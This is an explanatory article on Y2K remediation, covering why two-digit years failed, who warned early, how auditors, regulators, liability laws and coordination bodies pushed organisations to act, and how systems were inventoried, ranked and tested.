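# Y2K remediation: how programmers were mobilised against a fixed deadline

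## The two-digit year and the deadline it set

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was a fault in how computer programs handled dates. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so that 1997 became 97, and assumed that the first two were 19. These programs could not tell 2000 from 1900. In the second half of the 1990s, companies and governments in many countries searched their systems for this fault, repaired or replaced what they found, and tested the result. This work, known in the trade as remediation, had to be finished before the rollover, when clocks passed from 1999 to 2000. Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, puts the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $500 billion but warns that the evidence for this range is poor. Thomas ran the international Y2K services of the consultancy Deloitte & Touche for several years, so he has first-hand knowledge of the work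 and some professional interest in how it is judged.

Much of the faulty software ran on mainframes, the large central computers that banks, insurers and government departments used for payrolls, accounts and customer records. In *Computer Systems and the Millennium* (1996), Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology estimated from early experience that about 80% of mainframe systems had two-digit years in their programs. Much of this software was written in COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960 whose instructions resemble ordinary English. Some of it had been running for decades, and the people who wrote it had left, often without leaving a usable description of how it worked. Programmers called these old programs legacy systems. Dates also mattered in embedded systems, the computers inside equipment such as lifts, pumps and factory controllers. Owners did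 not always know that this equipment contained a computer.

### What goes wrong when 00 follows 99

Stored dates commonly used the layout YYMMDD, with two digits each for the year, month and day. In this form 31 December 1998 is 981231 and 1 January 1999 is 990101. Because the year comes first, a later date within a century is a larger number, so a program can sort records by date just by sorting the numbers.

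Dates stored with two-digit years work until the century changes. The last day of 1999 is 991231 and the next day is 000101, which is a smaller number, so a program that sorts records by date will put the first transaction of 2000 ahead of everything from the previous hundred years. Comparisons fail for the same reason. A shop terminal checks whether a payment card's expiry date is later than the current date. In December 1997 (9712, with the year first), a card valid until January 2000 (0001) appears to have expired long ago.

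Two-digit years could cause errors when a program subtracted dates in different centuries. Suppose a bank made a loan in 1997 for repayment in 2000. The program would calculate the length of the loan as 00 minus 97, which is −97 instead of 3. It might then stop, or, if the programmer had left no room for a minus sign, drop the sign and charge 97 years' interest. In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem gave the example of a program that could calculate the seven years from 1998 to 2005 as 93. The committee also noted that a program could keep running and produce bad data that nobody would notice until much later.

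Two-digit years could cause errors even before 2000. In 1992 Mary Bandar of Winona, Minnesota, who was 104, received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds. Her birth year was recorded as 88, and subtracting 88 from 92 gave an age of 4.

The Y2K problem also included several related faults. Thomas ranks the clocks in personal computers second after the two-digit year. In many PCs, the battery-powered clock chip advanced only the last two digits of the year, while the century was stored separately in memory and normally stayed at 19. After the rollover, such a PC could start up with the date 1900. Its operating system, DOS, did not accept dates before 1980, so it used a date in 1980 instead, and new files then sorted before old ones. (Thomas gives this date as 1 April 1980 and the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology gives it as 4 January, which appear to be the same figures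 read in British and American order.) Many of these PCs only needed the date set once by hand, but others needed new parts.

Most programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run machinery in factories and large buildings, also stored two-digit years, but few used the date. Thomas reports that when the food company Kraft tested 832 of its controllers, about a tenth had some date function, and 4% of those, or about three, had a fault. Kraft still treated every controller as critical because one wrong reading could lead it to ship undercooked food.

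Leap years were a separate problem. Century years are leap years only if they divide by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. Programmers who knew only the four-year rule got 2000 right by luck. Those who got it wrong had learned that century years are not leap years but had missed the 400-year exception. Leap years could also cause failures in software that had nothing to do with centuries. At one aluminium plant, the control system subtracted the day of the year from 366, reached zero on the last day of 1996, and shut the plant down, damaging equipment.

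Some programmers used certain year values as markers. They put 99 in the last record of a file, because it sorted to the end and 1999 seemed too far off to matter, or 00 in records that the program should skip. These programs would treat a real record from 1999 as the end of the file and skip real records from 2000.

### A sensible saving that outlived its reason

Early business computing ran on punched cards with 80 columns, roughly one character to a column, and a name, an address and an account number soon filled them. Magnetic storage was little better at first. According to Invention & Technology's *Why You Need To Understand Y2k* (1999), leasing a megabyte of disk space in 1963 cost about $175 a month, or around $900 in 1999 money, compared with less than ten cents by the end of the century. The essay estimates that leaving out the "19" saved very roughly 1% of all the space that data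 took up. Because the saving continued year after year, the essay reasonably calls the decision rational.

It is harder to explain why programmers kept using two-digit years once storage became cheap, even though COBOL allowed four-digit ones. The language's PICTURE clause lets the programmer declare how many characters a data item will occupy. Bob Bemer, an early contributor to COBOL who takes credit for the clause, argued in a 1997 statement that there would have been no problem had programmers written "PIC 9999" for years instead of "PIC 99".

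Two-digit years persisted because new systems had to work with old ones. IBM's System/360, the dominant mainframe family from 1964, had room for four-digit years. But IBM's rival Honeywell was selling a cheap machine that ran programs written for the older IBM 1401, so IBM made the 360 run them too, with their two-digit years. Customers kept their old programs, and new programs had to exchange data with them. Anyone who widened the date in one system had to arrange a translation for every system connected to it, so each organisation had a reason to wait.

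Programmers also assumed that their work would not last. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, had written such programs in the 1960s and 1970s, and reportedly told Congress in 1998 that it never entered their minds that the programs would survive more than a few years. Machines did change quickly, but organisations kept working code because replacing it cost money and introduced new errors.

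### One fixed deadline, many dates

Nobody could postpone 1 January 2000, but a program fails as soon as it has to handle a date in 2000. For software that works with future dates, such as mortgage programs, this may happen years earlier. At least one US state shortened its driving licences from four years to three so that it would not have to print an expiry date after 1999.

The most repeated story of an early failure is hearsay. Thomas was told that in the late 1980s the stock system of the retailer Marks & Spencer rejected a delivery of tinned meat because it read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900. In an oral history from Columbia Engineering, he is less sure of the shop ("I think it was Marks & Spencer") and adds that the replacement delivery was also rejected. In the parliamentary note of 1996, the computer ordered the goods to be thrown away. Something like this probably happened, though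 the details have changed in the retelling.

A better-documented case began on 28 December 1999, when card terminals made by the electronics firm Racal started rejecting sales in British shops. A spokesman for the bank HSBC explained in The Irish Times' *UK retailers hit by Y2K bug while airlines are upbeat* (1999) that the terminals looked four working days ahead, reached 1 January 2000, read the year as 1900 and stopped working properly. Racal had supplied some 180,000 terminals, according to The Register (1999), and the fault affected 20,000 of them. Shopkeepers telephoned for authorisation instead. HSBC expected the problem to clear by itself on 1 January, when both dates would fall in the same century. The bank said the terminals had been installed only that summer, when Y2K was already well known in the industry.

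Other dates came from accounting calendars and the leap year. Most of those in the table appear in Route Fifty's *Do not pass Go, do not collect 2000* (1999), written for government computer staff.

| Date | Why it mattered |
|---|---|
| 1 July 1999 | Fiscal year 2000 began in 46 US states |
| 9 September 1999 | 9/9/99 resembled a common dummy date |
| 1 October 1999 | Fiscal year 2000 began for the US federal government |
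| 1 January 2000 | The rollover |
| 29 February 2000 | Some programs did not expect a leap day |
| 31 December 2000 | Day 366 of a year that some programs ended at 365 |

Some of these dates caused less trouble than feared. One specialist told ESJ, in *Reminder* (1999), that the September fear might be unfounded because the marker was 99/99/99, which is not a real date. Pew Charitable Trusts reported in *First Y2K Doomsday Passes With Whimper Instead of Bang* (1999) that the start of the states' fiscal year passed quietly.

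Systems would encounter dates in 2000 at different times, so they had different repair deadlines. The research firm GartnerGroup, in a forecast carried by Route Fifty's *Beat the Clock* (1999), expected a quarter of all Y2K errors to appear during 1999, mostly in the second half, and only about a tenth in the two weeks after New Year's Day. Nobody had a good way to count errors, but the reasoning behind the forecast was sound. Six-month forecasting programs would reach dates in 2000 in July 1999 and quarterly ones in October, and their owners might not learn of these earlier deadlines until they had missed them. A fault in a monthly billing program could go unnoticed until the first bills of 2000 went out.

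### Who knew, and when

Bemer met the problem in about 1958, when a group of Mormons wanted to use computers for genealogy, which needs dates from more than one century. He devised the PICTURE clause in response, according to Time's *The History And The Hype*. According to Time's chronology, he and 47 colleagues began lobbying for four-digit years in 1960, but in 1967 the US National Bureau of Standards, under pressure from the Pentagon, kept the two-digit year.

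Bemer's own papers show that he once proposed a two-digit year himself. In January 1970 American National Standards Committee X3 published for comment a standard for exchanging dates between machines, which made two-digit years the rule and four-digit years an option. That July Bemer, by then at General Electric, drafted a directive to convert the company's date fields to the coming standards. He specified the form YYMMDD, arguing that it made sorting easier. *What's the Date?* (1971), an article in Honeywell's computer journal that later accounts treat as his first published warning, is mostly about the order of day, month and year. It advises "extreme caution" with shortened years in mechanical processing and does not mention 2000. His plainer warning, "Time and the Computer", appeared in the magazine *Interface Age* in 1979 and had little effect.

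Others noticed the problem independently but usually did not pursue it. When Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer operator, raised it with his manager in 1978, he was told that somebody would fix it in the 22 years remaining. By January 1985 programmers were discussing it on Usenet, an early network of online forums. *Computer bugs in the year 2000* (Kendall, 1985), posted there, singled out COBOL programs that had run for years and whose source code, the readable text that programmers edit, no longer existed. The profession knew about the fault, but nobody had both a budget and a reason to spend it on a fix that year.

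The New York Stock Exchange was an exception. The parliamentary note of 1996 records that it had completed its programme after seven years and $30 million, so the work must have begun by about 1989. This shows how long a thorough job could take at an organisation that started early and was in no rush.

De Jager tried again in September 1993 with an article in the trade weekly *Computerworld*, headlined "Doomsday 2000". Its opening, which RVS reproduces, compares the industry to a driver who sees the crash coming. De Jager called reluctance to face the problem a bigger obstacle than the dates themselves. He recalls that people laughed at him at first. Even an IBM manager remembers having to ask what Y2K was in 1995, after first noticing people who called themselves Y2K engineers.

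Awareness of the problem became widespread at about that time, but it was shallow. A British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995 found that 70% of IT managers were fully aware of the problem but only 15% of senior managers were, and that 8% of the organisations had carried out a full audit. In June 1996 the MP who raised the subject in the House of Commons said that he appeared to be the only member pursuing it (Hansard, 1996).

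An organisation that began work at the end of 1996 had three years until the rollover, but most companies, according to Thomas, aimed to finish by December 1998 to leave a year to spare. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology estimated that a typical medium-sized company, with some 12 million lines of code, would need 50 programmers for almost three years. At that rate, a company starting in December 1996 would finish at about the rollover, if it could find the programmers and nothing went wrong. At a conference in September 1996, none of the 300 delegates from banks, insurers and other firms was confident that their company would be ready, and ten said they already knew it would not be.

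## What made organisations act, and how they shared what they learned

The British survey that found IT managers far more aware of Y2K than senior managers probably took place in spring 1996. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology dates it to May 1995, but according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the science minister, Ian Taylor, reported its results in May 1996, and an article by the journalist Joanne Wallen suggests it took place that March. The date matters because consultants questioned the same 535 organisations again about a year later, after a publicity campaign had begun.

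Taskforce 2000 ran that campaign. The government set it up in July 1996 with the Confederation of British Industry (the main employers' body) and a trade association of software companies. It received a government grant of £170,000, which Taylor defended in The Independent as "seedcorn money", and had to raise the rest privately. It targeted the boards of large companies, expecting them to pass the demand down to their suppliers by writing Y2K conditions into contracts.

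In February 1997 Taylor gave Parliament the new results, recorded in Hansard. They showed that 93% of senior managers were aware of the problem and 65% of organisations had audited some of their systems, but only 9% had finished, compared with 8% the first time. Wallen adds that 28% of senior managers fully understood what Y2K meant for their business, up from 15%, and that 42% of companies had a budget for the audit. An audit of a large company takes many months, so the 9% may understate the work under way. Still, most of these companies had heard the warning but had not yet budgeted to find out how much they had to repair.

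Y2K was a hard thing to spend money on. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem observed in February 1999 that it competed poorly with matters such as market share and product development, and that few people wanted their names on a repair that might fail. A sales director quoted in The CFO described asking a finance director for £10 million just so that the computers could handle the date, with no business benefit to offer in return. (He was selling cheaper programming from abroad, so he had reason to stress the cost.)

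Some programmers later credited public panic with getting managers to act. Harihareswara (2019), in *Comparing Y2K and Climate Change*, spent a few hours looking through the research to test that idea and came away doubtful, finding that the media mattered but so did regulators, auditors, insurers and industry groups. Well before 2000, several of these could penalise a company for delay.

### Auditors, bank supervisors and securities regulators

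Company accounts normally assume that the business is a going concern, meaning that it will keep trading for the foreseeable future, and the auditor has to consider whether it will. A company that could not send out bills in January 2000 might not survive. By 1997, according to Thomas, most audit firms had written to their clients saying they would need certificates for all business-critical systems before approving the accounts on a going-concern basis.

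Accountancy Age's *2000 isn’t auditors’ problem* (1997) reported on British guidance from October of that year. Directors who could not give "robust" answers risked a qualified audit report, in which the auditor publicly states a reservation about the accounts. Some business deals were also at risk. In a management buy-out, directors might have to give an opinion on the company's solvency, and the law did not allow the auditor to qualify that opinion. These opinions looked 12 months ahead, so an auditor with doubts about January 2000 could block a deal a year earlier.

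American auditors had less to do. *Y2K and the Going Concern* (Journal of Accountancy, 1998) explained that management was responsible for assessing Y2K. Auditors did not have to carry out procedures solely to look for it, and had to investigate further only if they saw signs of trouble. *Auditor conservatism and voluntary disclosure* (Clarkson, Ferguson and Hall, 2003) found that clients of the six biggest audit firms disclosed more about their Y2K repairs than clients of other firms. Pressure from cautious auditors would explain this, but companies that hire big auditors may also differ in other ways. The study measured only what companies disclosed, so it does not show whether they repaired more.

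Banks also answered to supervisors, who could examine their systems and restrict their business. The Senate committee reported that by February 1999 federal regulators had given satisfactory Y2K ratings to 95% of American banks, thrifts (savings institutions) and credit unions. Banking, insurance and investment services were the furthest ahead, while health care, oil, farming and construction lagged. Supervision probably helped, but banks might have led anyway, because they had more money for computing than most businesses and had to handle dates in 2000 early for their loans and deposits.

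The best figures on the effect of any official measure come from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. In October 1997 its staff reminded companies that their duty to tell investors about significant risks covered Y2K, and in January 1998 they issued more specific guidance. The SEC's *Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure of Year 2000 Issues and Consequences* (1998) states that only 10% of annual reports filed in the first four months of 1997 contained the phrase "Year 2000". After the first notice, 25% of quarterly reports contained it, and after the second, 70% of annual reports did. Press coverage was growing over the same months, so the guidance cannot explain the whole increase, but such a steep rise so soon after the January notice suggests that the notice had some effect.

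SEC staff reviewed the filings of 1,023 companies and found many of the Y2K disclosures too vague to be useful. The commission issued stricter guidance in August 1998. A company had to report on Y2K if it had not finished assessing its systems, or if the consequences would be material "without taking into account the company's efforts to avoid those consequences". Directors could no longer stay silent on the ground that their repairs would work. They had to describe the company's readiness, costs, risks and contingency plans, and the SEC could refer companies that did not comply to its enforcement staff. Its chairman, Arthur Levitt, wrote to executives at more than 9,000 companies about the guidance.

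Even so, the Senate committee complained in 1999 that companies were reluctant to admit poor progress, and compared their self-reporting to students grading their own tests. Britain had a disclosure rule too, but IR Impact's *Countdown continues* (1999) pointed out that no British body clearly policed it.

### Customers, suppliers and the fear of lawsuits

Visa, the credit-card company, threatened fines of more than $160,000 a month for any of its 20,000 member banks, or any card processor or merchant, whose systems could not handle cards expiring in 2000 or later. Most had already done the work, and Visa was targeting a few slow partners. A manager at one of these firms could compare the cost of the repair with the monthly fine, which made the spending much easier to defend.

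Most companies simply asked their suppliers for written assurances. The auditors' letters set off a rush for these assurances, according to Thomas, and a supplier that could not give one might lose the customer. But it was not always clear what a certificate meant. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology noted that there was no standard definition of "millennium compliant" at the end of 1996. An American trade association charged $4,000 to assess a company's repair programme, but did not assess its products.

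Thomas reports that many suppliers also took advantage by making customers buy upgrades they did not need, and that some refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock. The demand for certificates did cause action, but some of that action did nothing to reduce the risk. Customers found it hard to refuse because nobody could say how large the risk was. In a National Academies study of the US Air Force, staff recalled that they could not quantify the danger, and some organisations responded by tolerating no Y2K risk. *Y2K scare*, by the economist John Quiggin (2005), argues that the nature of the problem drew an excessive response from large institutions.

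Fear of lawsuits lay behind the certificates. If a faulty system stopped a factory, the owner might sue the supplier, and shareholders might sue the directors. The Senate committee repeated some projections that put the total cost of litigation at $1 trillion. By mid-1999 insurance professionals were dismissing most such estimates as pure speculation, according to the Society of Actuaries' *The Untold Story of Risk and Insurance*. A board could doubt the total and still worry about its own share, but the same worry led lawyers to advise companies to say as little as possible about their systems.

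### Report cards and the President's Council

Federal agencies answered to Congress rather than to investors. Congressman Stephen Horn chaired the House subcommittee on government management, which held the first House hearing on Y2K in 1996 (Loeb, 2026, *New Initials, Old Issues*). Horn later issued quarterly report cards on the agencies' preparations. A poor report card carried no fine, but it publicly embarrassed the head of the agency. The Senate Special Committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), called Horn's oversight effective, but this was praise from fellow legislators, and the report presented no test of the claim. A year earlier, the committee had expected the government to miss the deadline for some mission-critical systems.

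In February 1998 President Clinton set up the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion under John Koskinen, a former deputy director of the White House budget office. By then there was little time to write new rules for the whole economy. The Senate committee concluded that top-down regulation was practical only in industries that already had strong regulators, such as finance. Small chemical producers had no such oversight. Information about who was ready also went out of date as soon as anyone published it, which would have made rules hard to enforce.

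Koskinen worked mainly through persuasion. In Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic*, he recalls asking each agency for a representative who could make decisions on the spot, because there was no time to check with headquarters. The council listed 25 areas where failures could seriously harm the country, from electricity to water treatment, and asked a national trade association in each to run a working group with a federal agency. Some associations objected that they wrote policy papers and lobbied but had never organised operations.

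Koskinen used embarrassment too. He arranged a meeting with the National Governors Association and invited every state to send its Y2K coordinator, expecting that any governor without one would quickly appoint one. He told governors, mayors and company presidents that they did not need to understand the problem, only to ask at every senior meeting how the work was going. He also pressed the working groups to publish quarterly progress reports from January 1999. The oil and gas industry feared that admitting it was 40% finished would alarm people. Koskinen replied that the public would trust an industry more for admitting this, because an industry that meant to lie would claim to be finished.

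The groups also let industries check on each other. Telephone companies assessed the power companies, banks assessed the telephone companies, and the power industry assessed both banks and telephone companies. A bank that needed working telephone lines had little reason to overstate its telephone company's readiness, so these assessments were probably more reliable than self-reports.

### Two laws on liability

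Almost as soon as Koskinen started, representatives of the finance and telecommunications industries complained to him that their lawyers had told them not to exchange Y2K information with competitors, because doing so might break antitrust law and anyone who relied on a mistaken statement could sue. A company that had tested a common piece of equipment therefore had good reason not to share the result.

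The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which became law in October 1998, limited companies' liability for Y2K statements made in good faith and eased the antitrust worry. Koskinen says it freed up the flow of information. But the Senate committee, which had championed the act, reported four months later that companies were still holding back, most often because they feared lawsuits or losing a competitive advantage. By February 2000 the committee was reporting that nearly every business with a website linked to a statement about Y2K. The act may have contributed to this change, but customers had been demanding such statements anyway.

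The Y2K Act of July 1999 dealt with lawsuits over Y2K failures, whereas the first act had protected what companies said about Y2K. It encouraged the two sides to fix a problem before or instead of going to court. It also based damages on proportionate liability, according to a lawyers' memorandum published by FindLaw. A company that was 10% to blame for a loss would normally pay only 10% of it, whereas under the traditional rule of joint and several liability it could have to pay the whole loss if the other defendants had no money. *Distributing liability* (Mulvin, 2020) describes the act as a major but temporary change to American law that strictly limited Y2K lawsuits.

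A law that limits companies' liability for failures can also weaken their reason to prevent them. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, had warned of this in a text preserved by the Alaska Legislature, arguing that no measure should give businesses an excuse to stop repairs already under way. The committee later said the act gave companies a further incentive to take care. The act probably had little effect on repairs either way, because less than six months remained before the rollover, and mattered more for deciding who would pay if the repairs failed.

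### Coordination in Britain and abroad

The Labour government elected in Britain in 1997 wanted a better-funded body than Taskforce 2000, so it created Action 2000, though the two continued side by side. According to Thomas, Action 2000's budget rose from £1 million to £17 million. In Britain, the readiness of essential services was independently assessed, not only self-reported, and the National Audit Office's *The Millennium Threat* (1999) sets out these assessments by sector. The UK government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) counts this assessment programme among the successes of Y2K, though the government was evaluating its own work.

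Other countries were further behind. Koskinen and the United Nations invited member states to a meeting in New York in December 1998. They hoped for about 30 countries and some 120 came, though Koskinen told Congress that probably half of them did not know why they were there. More than 170 attended a second meeting in June 1999, and the Senate committee said nearly all had begun a serious national effort by then. The meetings may have prompted some of them to act, but so may the deadline, which was six months closer.

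Delegates at the first meeting had seen the need for an international coordinating body, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center opened in February 1999 under UN auspices, with World Bank funding. It was formally separate from both institutions, which spared it some of their delays. Every ten days or so it sent a bulletin to more than 400 correspondents in over 170 countries, and it counted 45 regional conferences. Through this network, national coordinators learned how others had set up their programmes and which kinds of equipment had failed tests. In its final report, the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) claimed that sharing such information had saved many countries months of work. Its own staff wrote the report and the national coordinators reviewed it, so both groups had a stake in that claim. How much late starters gained is still disputed.

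## Finding the systems and choosing what to fix first

Organisations that decided to act on Y2K first had to find out which computer systems they had. Many had no complete list, let alone a list of the systems that handled dates. American federal agencies worked from *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

The guide divided the work into five phases. In the awareness phase, executives learned about the problem, agreed to back a programme and put a manager in charge. In the assessment phase, staff listed the agency's systems, worked out what would happen if each one failed, and ranked them. During renovation, they repaired or replaced systems and shut down those that nobody needed. They tested the corrected systems in the validation phase and put them back into daily use in the implementation phase. Company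 projects followed much the same order, according to Thomas.

GAO wanted agencies to finish renovation by mid-1998, leaving about 18 months for the last two phases. But by the end of August 1997 only half of the 24 largest departments and agencies had finished their assessments, and the other half accounted for about 70% of the expected cost. *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1998), a quarterly report from the White House Office of Management and Budget, shows that four departments had still not finished by May 1998.

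### Building the inventory

GAO told agencies to record who owned each system, which part of their work depended on it, what machine and programming language it used, and which other systems it exchanged data with. They also had to check whether they still had the source code. A computer runs a translated version of the source code, so a program could keep working for years after its source code was lost.

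Drawing on interviews with people already doing Y2K work, Smith, Müller and Tilley reported in *The Year 2000 Problem* (1997) that some organisations could not access up to 20% of their source code. These organisations had to reconstruct the code or replace the program.

Even when the source code existed, it might not match the program in use. Thomas once addressed 60 departmental IT directors from one of the hundred largest groups of companies on the London stock market. None of them was confident that they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors. Typically, programmers had corrected and improved private copies of the code without documenting the changes, and had since left. A repair team that fixed the dates in the official copy could unknowingly undo years of other corrections. This is one consultant's account of one meeting, but it fits what Smith and colleagues heard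 about missing code.

Outside suppliers often kept their source code to themselves and guaranteed only the latest version of a product. A customer that had skipped several versions might have to change its operating system before it could install the latest one. Some suppliers had gone out of business. Departments had also bought their own machines during the previous decade, so the central computing staff did not always know about them. Smith and colleagues expected a high-level inventory to take three to six months and knew of no tool that could automate it.

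Owners of equipment depended even more on the manufacturers, since a hospital could list every machine it owned and still not know which ones had a fault. In January 1998 the US Department of Health and Human Services wrote to more than 16,000 makers of medical and laboratory equipment, asking whether their products would work in 2000. By 1 May, more than five weeks after the deadline for replies, about 1,600 had answered, and many of those made no electronic products.

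Organisations also had to agree on what "ready" meant. In January 1997 the British Standards Institution published four rules. The current date could never interrupt a system's operation, and functions that used dates had to behave the same way before, during and after 2000. Every date had to include the century, or a clear rule had to determine it, and the system had to treat 2000 as a leap year. Thomas reports that contracts and audit standards increasingly referred to these rules.

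### From a list to a decision

The next step was impact analysis, in which staff worked out where each system used dates and how much of it they would have to change. Programmers began by searching the code for words such as "year" and "age". These searches missed dates stored under unexpected names and turned up items unrelated to dates, so each organisation had to build its own list of names and exceptions.

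Programmers then traced each date through the code, a technique called slicing. They could work forwards from a date to find what it affected, such as a customer's age, the expiry of a policy and the interest due. They could also work backwards from the age to find that it depended on the date of birth and today's date. Software helped with the tracing, but a person still had to judge what each item meant.

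Smith and colleagues report that some applications contained 40 to 50 different date formats, and that often as much as 10% of the source code needed changing. Managers tended to expect far less. One of the people they interviewed had offered organisations a free analysis of about a million lines of their code, and every time the number of faulty lines was several orders of magnitude above the computing chief's estimate. (Anyone offering free analyses may have hoped to sell repairs afterwards.)

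Most organisations that started late could not repair everything, so they had to choose. GAO told agencies that they must convert or replace mission-critical systems, should do the same for systems that supported important functions, and could leave those with marginal functions until later. Agencies were to rank systems mainly by how much harm a failure would do and when it would happen. GAO described this as more a business problem than a technical one, because the programmers who understood a system often did not know how much work would stop without it.

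Smith and colleagues recommended a similar triage, an idea they took partly from Peter de Jager. An organisation would repair its mission-critical systems whatever the cost, unless it was about to replace them, and could let the least important ones fail. The systems in between were the hard ones to decide on, and managers had to weigh their business value against cost, difficulty and the time left. Every system left unrepaired needed a contingency plan.

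These factors can conflict. In a hypothetical example, on 1 January 1999 a small water company has four faulty systems and one team, which can work on only one at a time.

| System | First failure | Harm | Time to fix and test | Manual fallback | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine dosing controller | 1 January 2000 | Unsafe water | 4 months | Dosing by hand, for a day or two | Replace first |
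| Customer billing | 31 January 2000 | No income | 7 months | Estimated bills, for one month | Repair second |
| Maintenance planner | 1 July 1999 | Missed inspections | 3 months | Wall chart, for as long as necessary | Leave, then repair third |
| Visitor passes | 1 January 2000 | Inconvenience | 1 month | Handwritten passes, for as long as necessary | Retire |

The maintenance planner fails first because it schedules work six months ahead. If the team repairs the systems in order of failure date, it will finish the planner in March and the dosing controller in July, but it won't finish billing until the end of February 2000, a month after the first bills are due. If it starts with the controller, it will finish that in April, billing in November and the planner at the end of February. The company can accept the planner's failure because staff can use a wall chart from July until the planner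 is repaired. This schedule leaves only a month between finishing billing and the rollover, so a long overrun on billing would still cause trouble.

Repair was the most common choice. Route Fifty's *OMB cracks 2000 whip, might suspend IT funds* (1997) reported that federal agencies planned to repair 62% of their mission-critical systems, replace 13% and retire 5%, while 19% were ready for 2000. Replacement could also solve other problems, and Thomas says suppliers and consultants often recommended it because it earned them more. But customers rarely resisted asking for new features, and many of these projects had too little time left for testing before the deadline.

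### What counted as mission-critical

The US government's main deadline, 31 March 1999, applied only to mission-critical systems, so an agency could improve its reported progress by changing which systems it listed as mission-critical. OMB issued guidelines on what to include, but each agency applied them for itself. The Social Security Administration counted systems that "support core business processes", according to Government Executive (1998). At the Defense Department, the inspector general found six components that listed all their systems as mission-critical and three that listed less than 10%. The department ran more than 25,000 information systems (Ackerman, 1999, *Military Planners Charge Into Year 2000 Theater of Battle*), and in August 1997 it had listed 3,695 of them as mission-critical.

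Agencies shortened their lists of mission-critical systems. OMB counted 8,562 across the government in August 1997 but only 6,123 at the deadline, according to Route Fifty's *OMB orders Y2K tests of critical services systems* (1999). By then 92% of the listed systems were ready, partly because of repairs and partly because the list was shorter. The table below uses GAO figures for three departments from Allbritton's *No. of Y2K 'Critical' Systems Drops* (1999), with the numbers of ready systems calculated from his percentages.

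| Department | Listed, August 1997 | Ready, August 1997 | Listed, early 1999 | Ready, early 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 1,239 | 10% (about 124) | 353 | 65% (about 229) |
| Housing and Urban Development | 231 | 22% (about 51) | 62 | 73% (about 45) |
| Defense | 3,695 | 18% (about 665) | 2,581 | 52% (about 1,342) |

The Defense Department had roughly doubled its number of ready systems. The housing department's readiness rate more than tripled, although it listed slightly fewer ready systems than before. Allbritton reports that the official rate for the whole government was about 79% shortly before the deadline, but would have been 55.6% if agencies had not dropped or redefined 3,323 systems. The 55.6% figure is too low because it counts all those systems as unready, including some that agencies had switched off.

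Agencies had ordinary reasons for removing systems from their lists. The Agriculture Department's project director said most entries on its first list were separate programs it had since combined, and the Forest Service alone went from 423 systems to 17. The housing department had shut down one data warehouse and replaced a contract-tracking system.

Robert Alloway, a former congressional Y2K specialist, thought that about 500 of the dropped systems had never belonged on the list, but he suspected that agencies had moved many others down a tier to escape attention. Staff on Congressman Stephen Horn's subcommittee had similar suspicions, and some agencies refused to explain their changes. But the subcommittee's staff director said the subcommittee had looked into this with GAO and found no evidence of agencies manipulating their lists.

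The timing gives the suspicion some support. The White House counted 7,343 mission-critical systems in August 1998, and agencies removed a net 1,220 in the seven months before the deadline, leaving 6,123. Over the next nine months the list grew slightly, to 6,175. But managers also have the most reason to clear out systems they don't need just before a deadline. The official percentages clearly overstated how much agencies had repaired, but it is much less clear whether anyone intended that.

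Federal officials kept no good account of the systems they had not classed as critical. In May 1998 every large agency told OMB that it was fixing its less critical systems too, at a lower priority. When Senator Ted Stevens of Alaska asked in June 1999 how many there were, OMB's director, Jacob Lew, had no number. Lew had also never seen Y2K spending divided between critical and other systems, according to the U.S. Senate's *Joint Hearing on Federal Agency Y2K Spending* (1999). Stevens worried that officials in Washington and people in remote areas would disagree about what was critical. After the rollover, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem noted that organisations might still have to deal with less critical systems whose repairs they had postponed.

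GAO found that the Defense Department had listed its mission-critical systems but was spending limited resources on less critical ones while most of the mission-critical systems still needed correcting. The department had not decided which systems mattered most to its work as a whole, so each component could follow its own priorities.

In March 1999 OMB began to look at services as well as systems. It chose 40 programmes, later 43, that directly affected people's health, safety or welfare, such as food stamps and Medicare, and told agencies to test each one from end to end. End-to-end testing was a better measure for the public because a benefit payment might depend on several agencies and a state government, and one faulty system could stop it. In December 1999, Nextgov's *Agencies '99.9 percent compliant' for Y2K* (1999) reported that all but eight of the 6,175 systems were ready, with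 six of the eight belonging to the military and two to the Justice Department.

### Searching equipment for rare faults

Programmers could expect to find date faults in an old billing program, but engineers checking embedded systems might examine hundreds of devices without finding one. Thomas mentions an oil company with more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. Most would have no fault, but the company could not identify the faulty ones by looking at them.

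Testing one device of each model was not enough, because two devices with the same name, model number and year could contain different chips. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem explained in February 1999 that a single circuit board could hold 20 to 50 chips from various manufacturers, who often did not know what the chips would be used for. The committee concluded that each chip had to be checked and tested.

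Kraft's tests of 832 controllers found about three that were faulty. Only 83 used dates at all, so an owner could rule out nine-tenths of them by first checking which ones did. The faults were in a subtraction routine and in the handling of leap days. Thomas quotes these figures from the International Y2K Cooperation Center, and other industries may have had different rates.

Faults were rare, but the center also explained that controllers that did fail tended to fail catastrophically, because they had little memory for error-handling code. A backup controller of the same design gave no protection, since it would fail in the same way.

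Other surveys found higher rates. According to a British government report quoted by Thomas, around 5% of embedded systems had failed tests in 1997, with a typical rate of about 15% in manufacturing and 50% to 80% among the more sophisticated systems. By May 1998, the US General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, had collected information on more than 6,000 building products and identified 5% as faulty. Some of these would only print the wrong year on a report. A survey that counts every wrong date will find many more faults than one that counts only equipment that stops working.

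According to the Senate committee's final report, projections from late 1998 and early 1999 put the failure rate for individual chips at 2% to 3%, but analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 predicted 0.001%, or one chip in 100,000. The oil company with 40,000 microprocessors would have 800 to 1,200 faulty ones at the earlier rate and probably none at the later rate.

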